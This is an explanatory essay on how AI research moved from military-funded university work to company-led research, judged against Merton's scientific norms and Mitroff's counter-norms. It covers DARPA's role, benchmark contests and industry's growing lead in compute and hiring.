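# How AI research became commercial, political and military, and what that did to its norms

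## What are research norms, and how could anyone tell that they have changed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things that otherwise take human intelligence, such as using language, recognising images or making plans. It began in the 1950s as a small subject, based mostly in universities and funded largely by government money, much of it military. As of late 2026, companies build the most capable systems, governments compete over them and armed forces use them. Researchers now work for different employers and under different pressures than the field's founders did, but it is harder to say whether they also follow different rules.

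Research norms are shared expectations about how researchers should behave, which colleagues enforce with approval, disapproval or penalties. A norm differs from a habit in that colleagues are indignant when someone breaks it. Most AI researchers write their papers in English, but this is only a habit, since nobody is indignant when one of them writes in French. Colleagues are indignant when a researcher invents a result, because that breaks a norm.

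### Merton's four norms

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton listed the norms that most later writers start from. *Causes and consequences of the shift in primacy*, a history of how universities turned towards applied science, traces the essay to the Nazi expulsion of Jewish scientists, the campaign for an "Aryan" physics, and Soviet claims that science only ever answered the technical demands of its day. Merton asked what kind of society lets science flourish, and answered in part that scientists share an ethos, a set of rules they consider morally right as well as efficient. He inferred these rules from scientists' writings about their calling and from their anger at people who broke them, not from a survey.

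Universalism is the norm that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, whatever the author's nationality, religion or class, and should open careers to anyone with the talent. An AI conference reviewer who follows this norm judges a paper by an unknown student by the same standards as one from a famous company.

Under Merton's norm of "communism", which many later writers call communalism, findings belong to the whole scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. An AI team follows the norm when it publishes how it trained a model, so that rivals can build on the work. Merton saw that the norm clashed with the patent system, and noted that some scientists had taken out patents to make sure that the public could use what they had found.

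Merton attributed disinterestedness to the institutions of science, not to selfless scientists. He argued that because rival experts can check a result, a scientist who cares only about his own career still does best by reporting it honestly. He thought there was no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. In AI, a company researcher would meet the norm by reporting a failure of the employer's model as plainly as a failure of a competitor's.

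Organised scepticism, finally, means suspending judgment and testing every belief against evidence and logic, including beliefs that a church, a government or a business would rather not have questioned. Outside researchers practise it in AI when they rerun a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, before accepting a developer's announced score.

### The moon scientists

The best-known attack on this picture is *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), by Ian Mitroff of the University of Pittsburgh. Mitroff spent three and a half years following 42 of the most prestigious scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks. He interviewed each of them four times, mostly between landings, which let him see who changed their minds about the moon's origin as new samples arrived. The scientists kept naming the same few colleagues as the ones who would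 never give up a pet theory.

Mitroff reports in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* that virtually the whole group laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer, and some defended having an emotional stake in the work. "The disinterested scientist is a myth," one told him, adding that such a person probably wouldn't be worth much as a scientist. Another argued that good science needs people to argue for each side of the evidence, and that nobody does this energetically without an emotional stake.

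Mitroff used such interviews to draw up a list of counter-norms, which the university course notes *Scientific norms and counter-norms* reproduce. The opposite of universalism is particularism, under which who makes a claim properly affects how others receive it. The opposite of communism is "solitariness", under which a scientist may protect a discovery and secrecy becomes a moral duty. Interestedness means serving one's own circle of colleagues, and organised dogmatism means believing one's own findings utterly while doubting everyone else's. Mitroff also claimed that science needs both norms and counter-norms, with each set restraining the other.

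How much this damages Merton's account depends on whether the counter-norms are really norms or only excuses. Mitroff granted that many of the reasons he heard might be rationalisations, and his scientists firmly distinguished fighting for a theory from cheating. Merton's claim was that mutual checking keeps scientists' passion from corrupting the results, not that they lack passion. The sample is also unusual. One interviewee warned that lunar physics was not typical of science, because theorists dominated it. Still, finding secrecy, partisanship and deference to big names among AI researchers today does not by itself show that norms have changed, because Mitroff found the same things among scientists on a government space programme half a century ago.

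Merton's rules can be norms even if scientists break them, just as a road can have a speed limit that most drivers exceed. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* quotes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's reminder that norms "are, of course, not behavior". They are standards by which people judge behaviour.

### What came after academic science

Merton described scientists who worked mainly for one another's esteem. From the 1990s, several scholars argued that science was ceasing to work this way. They disagreed about what was replacing the old system, and their accounts lead to different expectations for AI.

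John Ziman, a British physicist who became an observer of science policy, called the new arrangement "post-academic" science. In a 1995 Royal Society lecture reported by Times Higher Education, he argued that funders now choose which problems researchers work on. He allowed that the resulting science may be more relevant, but said that a few wild conjectures, some of which would have been revolutionary, are never considered.

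Ziman's book *Real Science* (2000), which the blog post *Post-Academic Science* (2009) quotes at length, compares an academic and an industrial code of research. The academic code, CUDOS, consists of Merton's norms plus originality. The industrial code, PLACE, describes research that is proprietary, local (aimed at a particular technical problem), authoritarian (directed by managers), commissioned and expert. Industrial scientists had always worked this way, but Ziman thought the mixing of the two codes inside universities was new. He still trusted post-academic scientists to say only what was true about subjects they knew, but he no longer expected them to tell the whole truth, because employers and clients often stop them from revealing discoveries or voicing doubts.

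Applied to AI, Ziman's account predicts that university groups will choose problems with a sponsor in mind, and that company reports will be accurate in each statement but leave out whatever is awkward. The evidence for it has to come from universities, because Ziman took secrecy within companies for granted. He supplied little such evidence. Andrew Aberdein's 2003 review of *Real Science* notes that the book rests on Ziman's long experience and contains no case studies. The physicist Philip Moriarty had already raised the same worry about nanoscience in *Reclaiming academia from post-academia* (2008), where he argued that publicly funded academics owe the public a kind of research that an entrepreneurial ethos cannot deliver.

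In 1994, Michael Gibbons and colleagues used the name "Mode 2" for research that starts from a practical problem and brings together whoever can help, across disciplines and institutions. "Mode 1" is the older, university-centred kind. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) points out that Gibbons and colleagues were recommending the shift as well as describing it. It adds that later fieldwork did not find the clean break they had announced, since academics took on outside partners but worked hard to keep their autonomy. If Mode 2 holds for AI, the difference between university and company laboratories should fade until it no longer predicts how people work. Houssard's comparison of AI papers and code found that the difference remains large.

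In Henry Etzkowitz's "triple helix" model, universities, companies and governments keep their distinct identities while taking on some of one another's work and negotiating the rules between them. If AI fit this model, professors would found companies, companies would publish papers, governments would fund and regulate both, and every party would make some concessions. The model assumes that all three need one another. Houssard argues that AI strains this assumption because industry now holds so many of the means of making discoveries.

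That imbalance is the starting point for "asymmetrical convergence", an idea Houssard takes from work by Moore and Frickel. It holds that universities and companies grow more alike, but on terms that usually favour the companies. In AI, this would mean that company laboratories borrow the outward forms of academic life, such as conference papers and visiting professors, while academics adopt something more important from industry, its sense of which problems matter. Moore and colleagues rejected the claim that industry dominates completely. Deciding between asymmetrical convergence and the triple helix requires measuring who moved further and who gained, which is much harder than showing that the two sides now mix.

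### Three changes that can happen separately

Commercialisation, politicisation and weaponisation often appear together in writing about AI, as if they were a single process.

Commercialisation happens when research moves into organisations that must earn a return on it, or when other organisations adopt their aims. A university department that starts choosing projects for their market value has commercialised, even if nobody has changed employer.

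A subject is politicised when it becomes prominent in politics, draws in more actors and divides them. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, take these three criteria from political science and judge that AI meets them, most visibly since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A technology that affects everyone arguably belongs in democratic debate, and they do not treat politicisation as bad in itself, but they complain that much of the current debate leaves citizens little room to decide anything.

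Weaponisation covers the use of AI in weapons, targeting, military planning and intelligence, and also the steering of research towards those uses.

Research can be commercial without being political or military. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes the work as conceived, executed and funded inside a corporate lab. No armed force directed it, and no election depended on it. The prize is also one of the most traditional rewards in science, which is a reason not to assume that commercial research must violate scientific norms.

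### What would count as evidence

Suppose an AI laboratory publishes its model's test scores but keeps the training method secret. To tell whether a norm has changed, one has to find out what researchers say is right, what they do, and what gets them rewarded or punished, since these can differ.

Surveys can measure what researchers say is right. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* (Brooker and Allum, 2024) used answers from 39,699 researchers, most of them in Europe. The questionnaire asked whether researchers should, for example, "openly share new findings with colleagues". Separate questions asked how often respondents had done any of eight dubious things in the past three years, such as failing to disclose a conflict of interest (a tie, such as employment or funding, that could make a researcher's judgment less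 reliable). Such questions are crude. The two on disinterestedness asked about personal beliefs influencing intellectual work and about changing topics to get funding, so neither would detect a problem with a researcher who holds shares in the company whose model he is testing.

The norms that researchers profess are also a poor guide to how they behave. *Why researchers cut corners* (Brooker, 2026), a smaller follow-up survey of 3,050 volunteers, found that people more committed to organised scepticism and universalism reported somewhat fewer questionable practices, with coefficients of −0.15 and −0.14. Those who felt more pressure to publish reported somewhat more, with a coefficient of 0.12. These associations are weak, rely on self-reports, and cannot establish what causes what.

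A gap between ideals and conduct is not a sign of recent decline. For *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Melissa Anderson and colleagues surveyed 3,247 American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. Most subscribed to the traditional ideals, but on average they saw their colleagues' typical behaviour as closer to the counter-norms, especially in competitive fields. A survey cannot show whether they judged their colleagues too harshly, so evidence about conduct is better taken from records of what people published, what they released, whom they worked for and what they disclosed.

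Rewards and punishments are the most telling evidence and the hardest to collect. *Debunking the Myth of Value-Neutral Virginity* compares some breaches of scientific norms to jaywalking, because people commit an offence often and openly when the community ignores it. What people hide therefore shows which rules they still expect others to enforce. A scientist may say openly that he is keeping an exciting result to himself until publication, yet never admit to leaving studies with unwelcome results unpublished.

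Merton used the same reasoning on the First World War, when German, French and English scholars accused one another of nationalist bias and incompetence. He took the quarrel as proof that universalism survived, because "bias" was still an insult. In other settings, he observed, the same loyalty is praised as patriotism. This reasoning risks making norms impossible to refute, since even a breach counts as evidence for them. But it also offers a way to recognise a real change. If the secretive laboratory hides its reasons or apologises, and critics complain, the norm of sharing is under strain but survives. If nobody remarks on the secrecy, the norm has weakened. If colleagues praise the laboratory for its restraint and condemn another for publishing, a different norm has replaced it, much like the dutiful secrecy on Mitroff's list.

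Such a test can mislead in two ways. It can compare AI research today with Merton's ideal, when the fair comparison is with how AI researchers behaved earlier. It can also overlook changes in who is in the sample. If many researchers move from universities to companies, average conduct across the field will shift even if each workplace keeps the same rules.

### Who answers to whom

Norms need someone to enforce them, so they depend on accountability, that is, having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Calling a researcher "accountable" means little without specifying to whom, for what, and what happens if the explanation fails.

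Merton described scientists as answering to other scientists for the soundness of their claims, and losing standing if they fail. He thought this worked because other scientists could check the work, whereas the clients of doctors and lawyers mostly cannot. He warned that scientists gain reasons to evade the rules when they deal mainly with laypeople, and that experts can abuse their authority once qualified peers no longer keep them in check.

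An AI researcher who leaves a university for a company may still send papers to reviewers who can reject them. She now also answers to a manager, who judges whether her work helps the product and can end the project or her job. The company answers to investors for its returns, to customers for what it sells them and to courts for the harm it does. If it sells to an army, it also answers to a procurement office. The researcher is still accountable, and some of these parties can impose far heavier penalties than a reviewer can. But few of them can judge whether her results are true, and the peers who could may never see the data.

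Chesterman and Loy hold that academic authority rests on practices such as peer review, open methods and organised scepticism, and on enough independence from political and commercial power for those practices to work. Ziman, in *Ciencia y sociedad civil*, likewise defended autonomous academic science as a source of impartial knowledge that can offset the biases of post-academic science. Both arguments depend on there being people who are competent to check AI research and independent of the organisations they check. But independence can also let researchers avoid answering to anyone. Taxpayers who fund a laboratory, and people whom its products may harm, have a reasonable claim to some say in what it does, even though they lack the expertise to review its papers.

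## Was AI ever a purely academic subject?

Two of the four people who proposed AI's founding workshop worked in industry, and the US military paid for most of the American research that followed. The common story that academics founded AI as a pure science, and that companies and armies later took it over, is therefore mostly wrong about how the field began. But it has some truth in it, because for about a decade the military asked for very little in return for its funding.

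### Who paid for the first programs

In September 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence". His co-applicants were Marvin Minsky, another young mathematician, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, reports that the foundation's officers were sceptical and that McCarthy needed Shannon's reputation to get a proper hearing. The foundation granted $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries, and the companies paid their own staff. The workshop met in 1956 and received no government money.

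The government was already funding the research, though. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported at Dartmouth on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. The US Air Force had paid for almost all of it through its think tank, the RAND Corporation. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network (a system of simple linked units loosely modelled on brain cells), in a university laboratory with Navy money. McCarthy and Minsky started their AI project at MIT in 1957 on a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they helped supervise his mathematics students.

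IBM soon lost interest in AI. An internal report of about 1960 argued against broad support for it, which left the field even more dependent on the government.

None of this made AI unusual. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023) that military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s and spent far more on air defence computers and missile guidance than on AI. Hardly any expensive American science of the period was purely academic if judged by who funded it.

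### An indulgent patron

The US government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. ARPA, which became DARPA in the 1970s with a D for Defense, turned AI from a few small projects into a large field. Its computing office opened in 1962 under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who told the Pentagon that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems. His rule was to fund people rather than projects. He and his successors gave money to well-connected groups without competitive review and without specifying what they had to deliver. At MIT, a large computing project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few set objectives.

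Researchers could choose their own problems, as Merton's scientists were supposed to, but entry to the favoured group depended heavily on connections. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history based on archives and 45 interviews, quote the Stanford researcher Edward Feigenbaum's recollection that a student of Newell, Simon or Minsky was "in". A small circle of grant-holders met for a few days at a time and helped ARPA plan its next year or two of spending. Licklider taught at MIT, sent it government money, rejoined its faculty to run the project he had funded, and then went back to ARPA. Merton's norm of universalism had little influence on this system. Its informality did not make it wasteful, since it also paid for the early internet, computer graphics and the sharing of one computer among many users.

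Historians disagree about whether military money shaped the ideas. Haigh cites Paul Edwards, who argued that under ARPA's influence AI became part of an attempt to seal off the United States behind advanced technology. Haigh sees the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their private obsessions. Minsky reportedly claimed that Defense Department money was less intellectually corrupting than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been. There is good evidence that researchers were free in their daily work, but ARPA decided which handful of laboratories had the computers and justified that choice by a military need. A researcher could therefore choose his own problems and still owe his position to Cold War funding.

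Freedom also failed to produce the mutual checking that Merton expected of scientists. Koch and Peterson call early AI a "proto-science", in which rival schools gathered around a few leaders and had no agreed way to settle who was right. Researchers showed off programs that solved puzzles and promised that harder problems would follow. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The agency was badly placed to notice such failures because some of its programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work. One way to assess a project was to watch how nervous the speaker looked. The grant-holders also kept to a code of silence so as not to embarrass one another in front of the managers.

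### Mansfield and Lighthill

The pressure for change came from opponents of military influence. During the Vietnam War, anti-war protests drove Minsky's laboratory to work behind locked doors. In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without a direct and apparent military use. (Haigh dates the explicit restriction on ARPA to a 1973 law.) The amendment was a measure against the militarisation of universities, and it moved some basic computing research to the civilian National Science Foundation. But it also pushed part of AI closer to the military, because AI researchers who kept Pentagon funding now had to show that their work was useful for war.

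It is less clear how sharply the old freedom ended. According to the National Research Council, funding for the leading laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, but DARPA demanded more interim reports and more tangible results. Feigenbaum remembered that researchers knew almost nothing about military needs and wrote such poor justifications that DARPA's staff added their own to the proposals. The applicants never saw this military language, which students later obtained through freedom of information requests. For the best-connected researchers, then, the requirement was at first mostly paperwork.

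Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey the field, and his report of 1973 was harsh. He supported practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed the ambitious research meant to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. Haigh states that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's main AI centre. So the report served a decision the council already wanted to make, although it looked like organised scepticism, with an outsider testing claims that insiders had been too polite to test.

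Membership of the main American interest group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Many accounts place a first "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest, in these years after Lighthill. This growth counts against a general collapse, but it doesn't rule out a funding squeeze, because membership measures interest rather than money. Haigh suspects that a few elite laboratories suffered and that their members, who later wrote the memoirs, mistook their own troubles for those of the field.

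### Professors with companies

The first commercial wave grew out of research these patrons had paid for. In 1965 Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. NASA and later DARPA supported it. DENDRAL became the model for expert systems, which apply hundreds of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Researchers then removed the rules from a later medical system, leaving a "shell" that companies could sell and customers could fill with rules about any subject.

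XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), worked out which parts each customer's order required. By DEC's own account, its annual savings from XCON and a companion program came to over $40 million, which seemed to prove the commercial case for AI. Professors went into business too. Feigenbaum cofounded three companies, McDermott founded another, and MIT produced two firms selling computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI, according to Haigh's later column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). By 1985 investment had reached an estimated $1 billion a year, according to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026).

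Some researchers foresaw the crash. At the field's annual American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale (a different McDermott) introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" by imagining that every startup failed, government programmes collapsed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He called this scenario unlikely, but much of it happened within five years. Expert systems could not learn, and they gave unreliable answers when a case fell outside their rules. They were also expensive to keep up to date, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. Cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines. Senator notes that none of the four best-known firms that built expert systems and sold the tools for them exists today.

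AI had entrepreneurial professors, corporate research groups and a frantic job market decades before the present boom. But the earlier products disappointed their buyers, so companies lost interest and left the field to the universities and DARPA again.

### The race with Japan

The boom coincided with AI's first international race. In the early 1980s Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers suited to AI. Feigenbaum campaigned to present the project as a grave economic threat to the United States, and argued that only massive public investment in expert systems would keep America ahead. He was also a founder of companies that sold them, which was a conflict of interest whether or not it affected his judgment. Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, and the European Community responded with ESPRIT.

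DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history, describes a plan to advance a whole field at once. Better chips would go into faster computers, which would run AI software that let machines see, hear, speak and reason like people. To interest the armed forces, DARPA chose a demonstration project for each service: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy.

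The programme changed who did the research and what kind of research they did. About 60% of its money went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms. According to the National Research Council's history, total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, while the share for applied work rose from 58% to 69%. The race with Japan shifted the field towards applications, but spending on basic research still nearly doubled, from $44 million to $86 million.

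Strategic Computing never produced the promised machine intelligence, and Japan's project also missed its original goals. DARPA gave up on the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, although related work at Carnegie Mellon laid foundations for later ones. Speech recognition made good progress. The agency then shifted its attention to high-performance computing for scientific problems.

Defenders of the spending point to DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which helped the US military schedule troop and equipment movements for the Gulf War of 1990–91. One of the two firms behind it, ISX, had begun as the government business of Teknowledge, one of the failed expert-systems companies. Several accounts claim that DART alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. The National Research Council traces a milder version to a 1994 report by the American Association for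 Artificial Intelligence, which paraphrased a former ARPA director as saying that the tool had "justified" the agency's entire investment. The director was judging his own agency's spending, and the association was the professional body of the people who received the money. DART was evidently useful, but the claim that it repaid the spending is unproven, because the remark comes with no estimate of what the deployment would have cost with older planning methods.

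DARPA was not keen on an independent assessment of the programme either. It commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, then argued with Roland's university for months over who would control the findings. A new office director decided that DARPA should not sponsor the book, because a favourable account would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. Roland finished the book after the money ran out.

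### Objectors

A few computer scientists objected to the purpose of the work as well as its exaggerated promises. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had written ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, and he was alarmed at how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as those of a judge or a psychiatrist, even if computers can perform them. He also asked his colleagues what DARPA's speech recognition research was for. He answered that the Navy hoped to control ships by voice and that the research would make it easier for governments to listen in on telephone calls, and he thought researchers were responsible for such foreseeable uses.

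Weizenbaum had worked with ARPA money, and he kept his professorship after the book appeared. His penalty was the disapproval of his peers. "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy's review, called the book moralistic and incoherent. The field's leading researchers seem to have accepted military funding as normal, but they came close to treating it as a breach of norms to tell colleagues that their research was immoral.

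Organised opposition came with the arms build-up of the 1980s. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of discussions among researchers in California in 1981, and one of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had helped to build the ARPA network that preceded the internet. In 1984 the group published a critique of Strategic Computing, arguing that it was unwise to rely on AI in battle, where many events are ones no programmer has foreseen, and that faster weapons would tempt commanders to leave more decisions to machines. The brittleness of expert systems bore out the first argument. There is little sign that the protest changed the programme, which shrank because of disappointing results and budget cuts.

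### The contest as a measure of good research

DARPA's most lasting effect on research norms came from a cheap experiment in speech recognition. An earlier DARPA speech recognition programme, which cost $3 million a year from 1971 to 1976, had ended in a quarrel because nobody had decided in advance how to test the results. One Carnegie Mellon system arguably met the targets, but some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency refused to extend it.

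In 1985 a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest. The agency would set a task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and score each team's program on recordings that were new to it. The team with the highest score would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first round in 1987. A rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon competed against a statistical one from the firm BBN, which used examples to calculate the most probable words. BBN's system, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won narrowly that year and easily the next, against a larger field.

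Koch and Peterson argue that the new benchmarks changed what counted as progress. A researcher now had only to beat the best previous score on a task somebody else had chosen, without having to explain the mind or persuade a rival school. By Merton's standards this was in some ways an improvement. Entries were scored regardless of anyone's reputation, the rules required teams to share, and outsiders could defeat a famous laboratory. But researchers lost autonomy because DARPA now decided which problems mattered, and one speech researcher complained that it was like going back to first grade.

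The contests also narrowed what researchers valued. Early machine learning papers often included a curve showing how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of final accuracy scores largely replaced these curves, and a record score gradually became almost necessary for publication at the main conferences. Other virtues, such as being able to explain why a program worked, counted for less. Several competing methods still flourished until about 2012.

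DARPA did not create this culture alone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) agrees that the agency had the authority and the money to make such contests the norm, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes a parallel development in universities. David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online, and academics began to rank their algorithms on them without a funder telling them to. Koch and Peterson's evidence is also stronger on how the system worked than on what it caused. They interviewed the officials who introduced the contests, and those officials have reason to think the contests were important. Their count of 90,000 papers starts in 1993, six years after the first contest.

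Koch and Peterson still explain persuasively why benchmarks later suited companies. DARPA had designed its benchmarks to discipline academics, but it had also picked tasks of commercial as well as military value and invited industrial laboratories to compete. Firms such as Netflix later ran their own contests. Once neural networks began to improve reliably with more data and computing power, rich companies had an advantage because they could raise their scores by spending money, without waiting for a new idea. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the improvement might diminish but was at least "guaranteed".

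### What really was different

Much of what people now describe as the corruption of AI existed before 2011. Researchers depended on a few rich patrons, exaggerated what their programs could do, founded companies and used a foreign rival to argue for public money. Military research also continued to lead to consumer products. In *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) credit DARPA's programmes of the 2000s with the first self-driving cars and with the assistant project that led to Siri, which Apple put on its phones in 2011. All three had been managers at DARPA, so they are not neutral, but Siri's origin in that project is well established.

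AI research used to be more open, at least about methods. Academic groups built their reputations by publishing, and DARPA could make sharing a condition of entry to its speech contests because it was paying for the work. No funder can impose that condition on a company that finances its own research. But DARPA hid the military reasons for the work, even from the researchers.

Private ownership of AI technology was growing well before the present boom. The number of AI-related patents granted each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Private firms, led by IBM, held the vast majority. But those patents mostly covered components of larger products, and patents are public documents. University groups could still build systems as good as any company's, and they often competed with companies on equal terms in the contests of the 1990s and 2000s.

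In the 1980s, a professor who disliked what companies or the Pentagon wanted could turn them down and still do leading research on an ordinary grant, because the work was cheap. Senator compares the roughly $1 billion that investors put into AI in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in 2024. The two estimates do not measure quite the same thing, but the second is more than eighty times the first even after inflation.

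## How did companies come to lead AI research?

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to recognise objects in photographs, and beat every rival by a wide margin. AlexNet was an early success for deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples. The team had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, which almost any computer science department could have afforded. Yet ten years later universities built hardly any of the largest AI models.

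### What deep learning rewarded

Deep learning models usually improve when researchers make them bigger and train them on more data. Both require more compute, the computing power used to train and run models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training compute has doubled every six months on average since the early 2010s, whereas computer chips have traditionally taken about two years to double in power. Better chips alone could not meet the demand, so anyone who wanted to lead had to buy more of them.

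Large technology companies already had the data, computing power and engineers that the method needed. Their services produced data as a by-product. They ran data centres for their own products, and several also rented out computing power, so their researchers could use the machines free or at a discount. They employed engineers who could make many processors work on one task, which is a specialism in itself, and who could respond when hardware failed during a training run. Single PhD students or small teams do much of the machine learning research in universities, and they rarely have such staff.

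Data was probably the least decisive of these advantages. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, cites as an example the roughly 100 billion messages that WhatsApp users sent each day in 2020. But WhatsApp encrypts those messages, so its owner cannot simply train a model on them, and academics had assembled ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train AlexNet. Universities found it harder to match the companies' computing hardware. In 2021, teams with industry authors at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, reported using hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did. Plenty of company researchers worked with ordinary equipment, as Besiroglu and colleagues note, but companies ran nearly all the projects that needed the most computing power.

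### Hiring the professors and their students

Much of the practical knowledge needed to make deep learning work was unwritten, so companies had to hire the people who had it. Hinton soon took leave from the University of Toronto to join Google. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the wider move to industry in a 2023 study in *Science*. According to Brookings' summary of the study, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took industry jobs in 2004. By 2020 almost 70% did, compared with 30% to 40% in the life sciences over the same period.

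Companies also hired established academics. Their recruitment of AI faculty from American computer science departments grew eightfold after 2006. Some kept their university posts while working for a company. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) identified 3,965 AI researchers who had published with both a university team and a company team.

The hiring then reinforced itself. Students who wanted to work on the largest models had to go to the companies that had the machines, and each departure left fewer academics to teach the next students. Ahmed raised this worry in an interview for Eastwood's *Study*, an article from MIT's business school. He added that young academics would tend to follow industry's lead if its benchmarks prevailed.

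### Priced out of the largest experiments

Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable models and classed as "large-scale" those in the top quarter by compute for their time. University laboratories built around 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working alone built 81% in 2022. Joint teams from universities and companies had built about a fifth since 2012, and Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that these partnerships helped companies take the lead by moving academics into industry jobs.

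The best-known figure from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson is that industry models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. The figure covers only models tested on ImageNet and measures size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, so it is a rough proxy for compute in image recognition. The gap was wider in other branches of AI. The largest model of its kind from an academically led team, ProtT5-XXL, which works on proteins, was trained on supercomputers at an American national laboratory but used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest.

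These differences suggest that universities had fallen behind, because academics wanted more computing power than they could get. Demand for AI chips on Canada's national research computing platform rose 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. Some academics may also have preferred smaller experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues grant that academic research is more varied and often needs little compute.

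DARPA had encouraged researchers to compete on benchmarks, which score results regardless of the resources used, so the shortage put universities at a disadvantage. Across 20 benchmarks, companies held the record, alone or with a university partner, 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022.

Other sciences also have companies far richer than any university, but companies and universities still divide the work. In drug research, academics can look for new biological targets at a reasonable cost while companies pay for clinical trials. Thompson told Eastwood that AI work is harder to divide, because a new version of ChatGPT has to build on the entire existing model. Basic and applied research also overlap. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. It was a fundamental advance that companies put into their systems almost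 immediately. A university that cannot run the applied system may therefore be unable to do the basic research.

Public money did not fill the gap. American federal agencies, excluding the Defense Department, allocated about $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019. The figure understates government spending, and the omission is serious because the Pentagon largely built the field. Even so, professors seeking civilian grants were competing for small shares of a budget that a single company could match with its spending on one laboratory.

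Many academics adapted by working on models that companies had released. Google published the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it or related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Released models let small groups do research on systems they could not have trained themselves, but the groups depended on companies continuing to release them.

### Most of the models, few of the papers

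The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of "notable" models, which it chooses for their performance, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts 95 of them for 2025. Companies built 87 on their own and five with universities. Other organisations built two, and a university built one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

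Universities, though, publish far more AI papers than companies do. Of the AI publications in 2024 whose authors' employers were known, 68.1% came from universities and 11.5% from industry. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found a similar pattern among preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. They used a language model to sort 44,832 AI preprints from 2025 by the authors' employers. It labelled 18,335 as purely academic, 2,594 as purely industrial and 7,441 as a mix of the two, and could not place the other 16,462. The researchers checked 50 of the unplaced papers by hand and found that 62% were academic and 30% mixed. If those 50 are representative, about 64% of all the preprints came from universities alone and about 9% from companies alone. Over a third would have at least one company author,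 so companies contribute to many more papers than they write alone.

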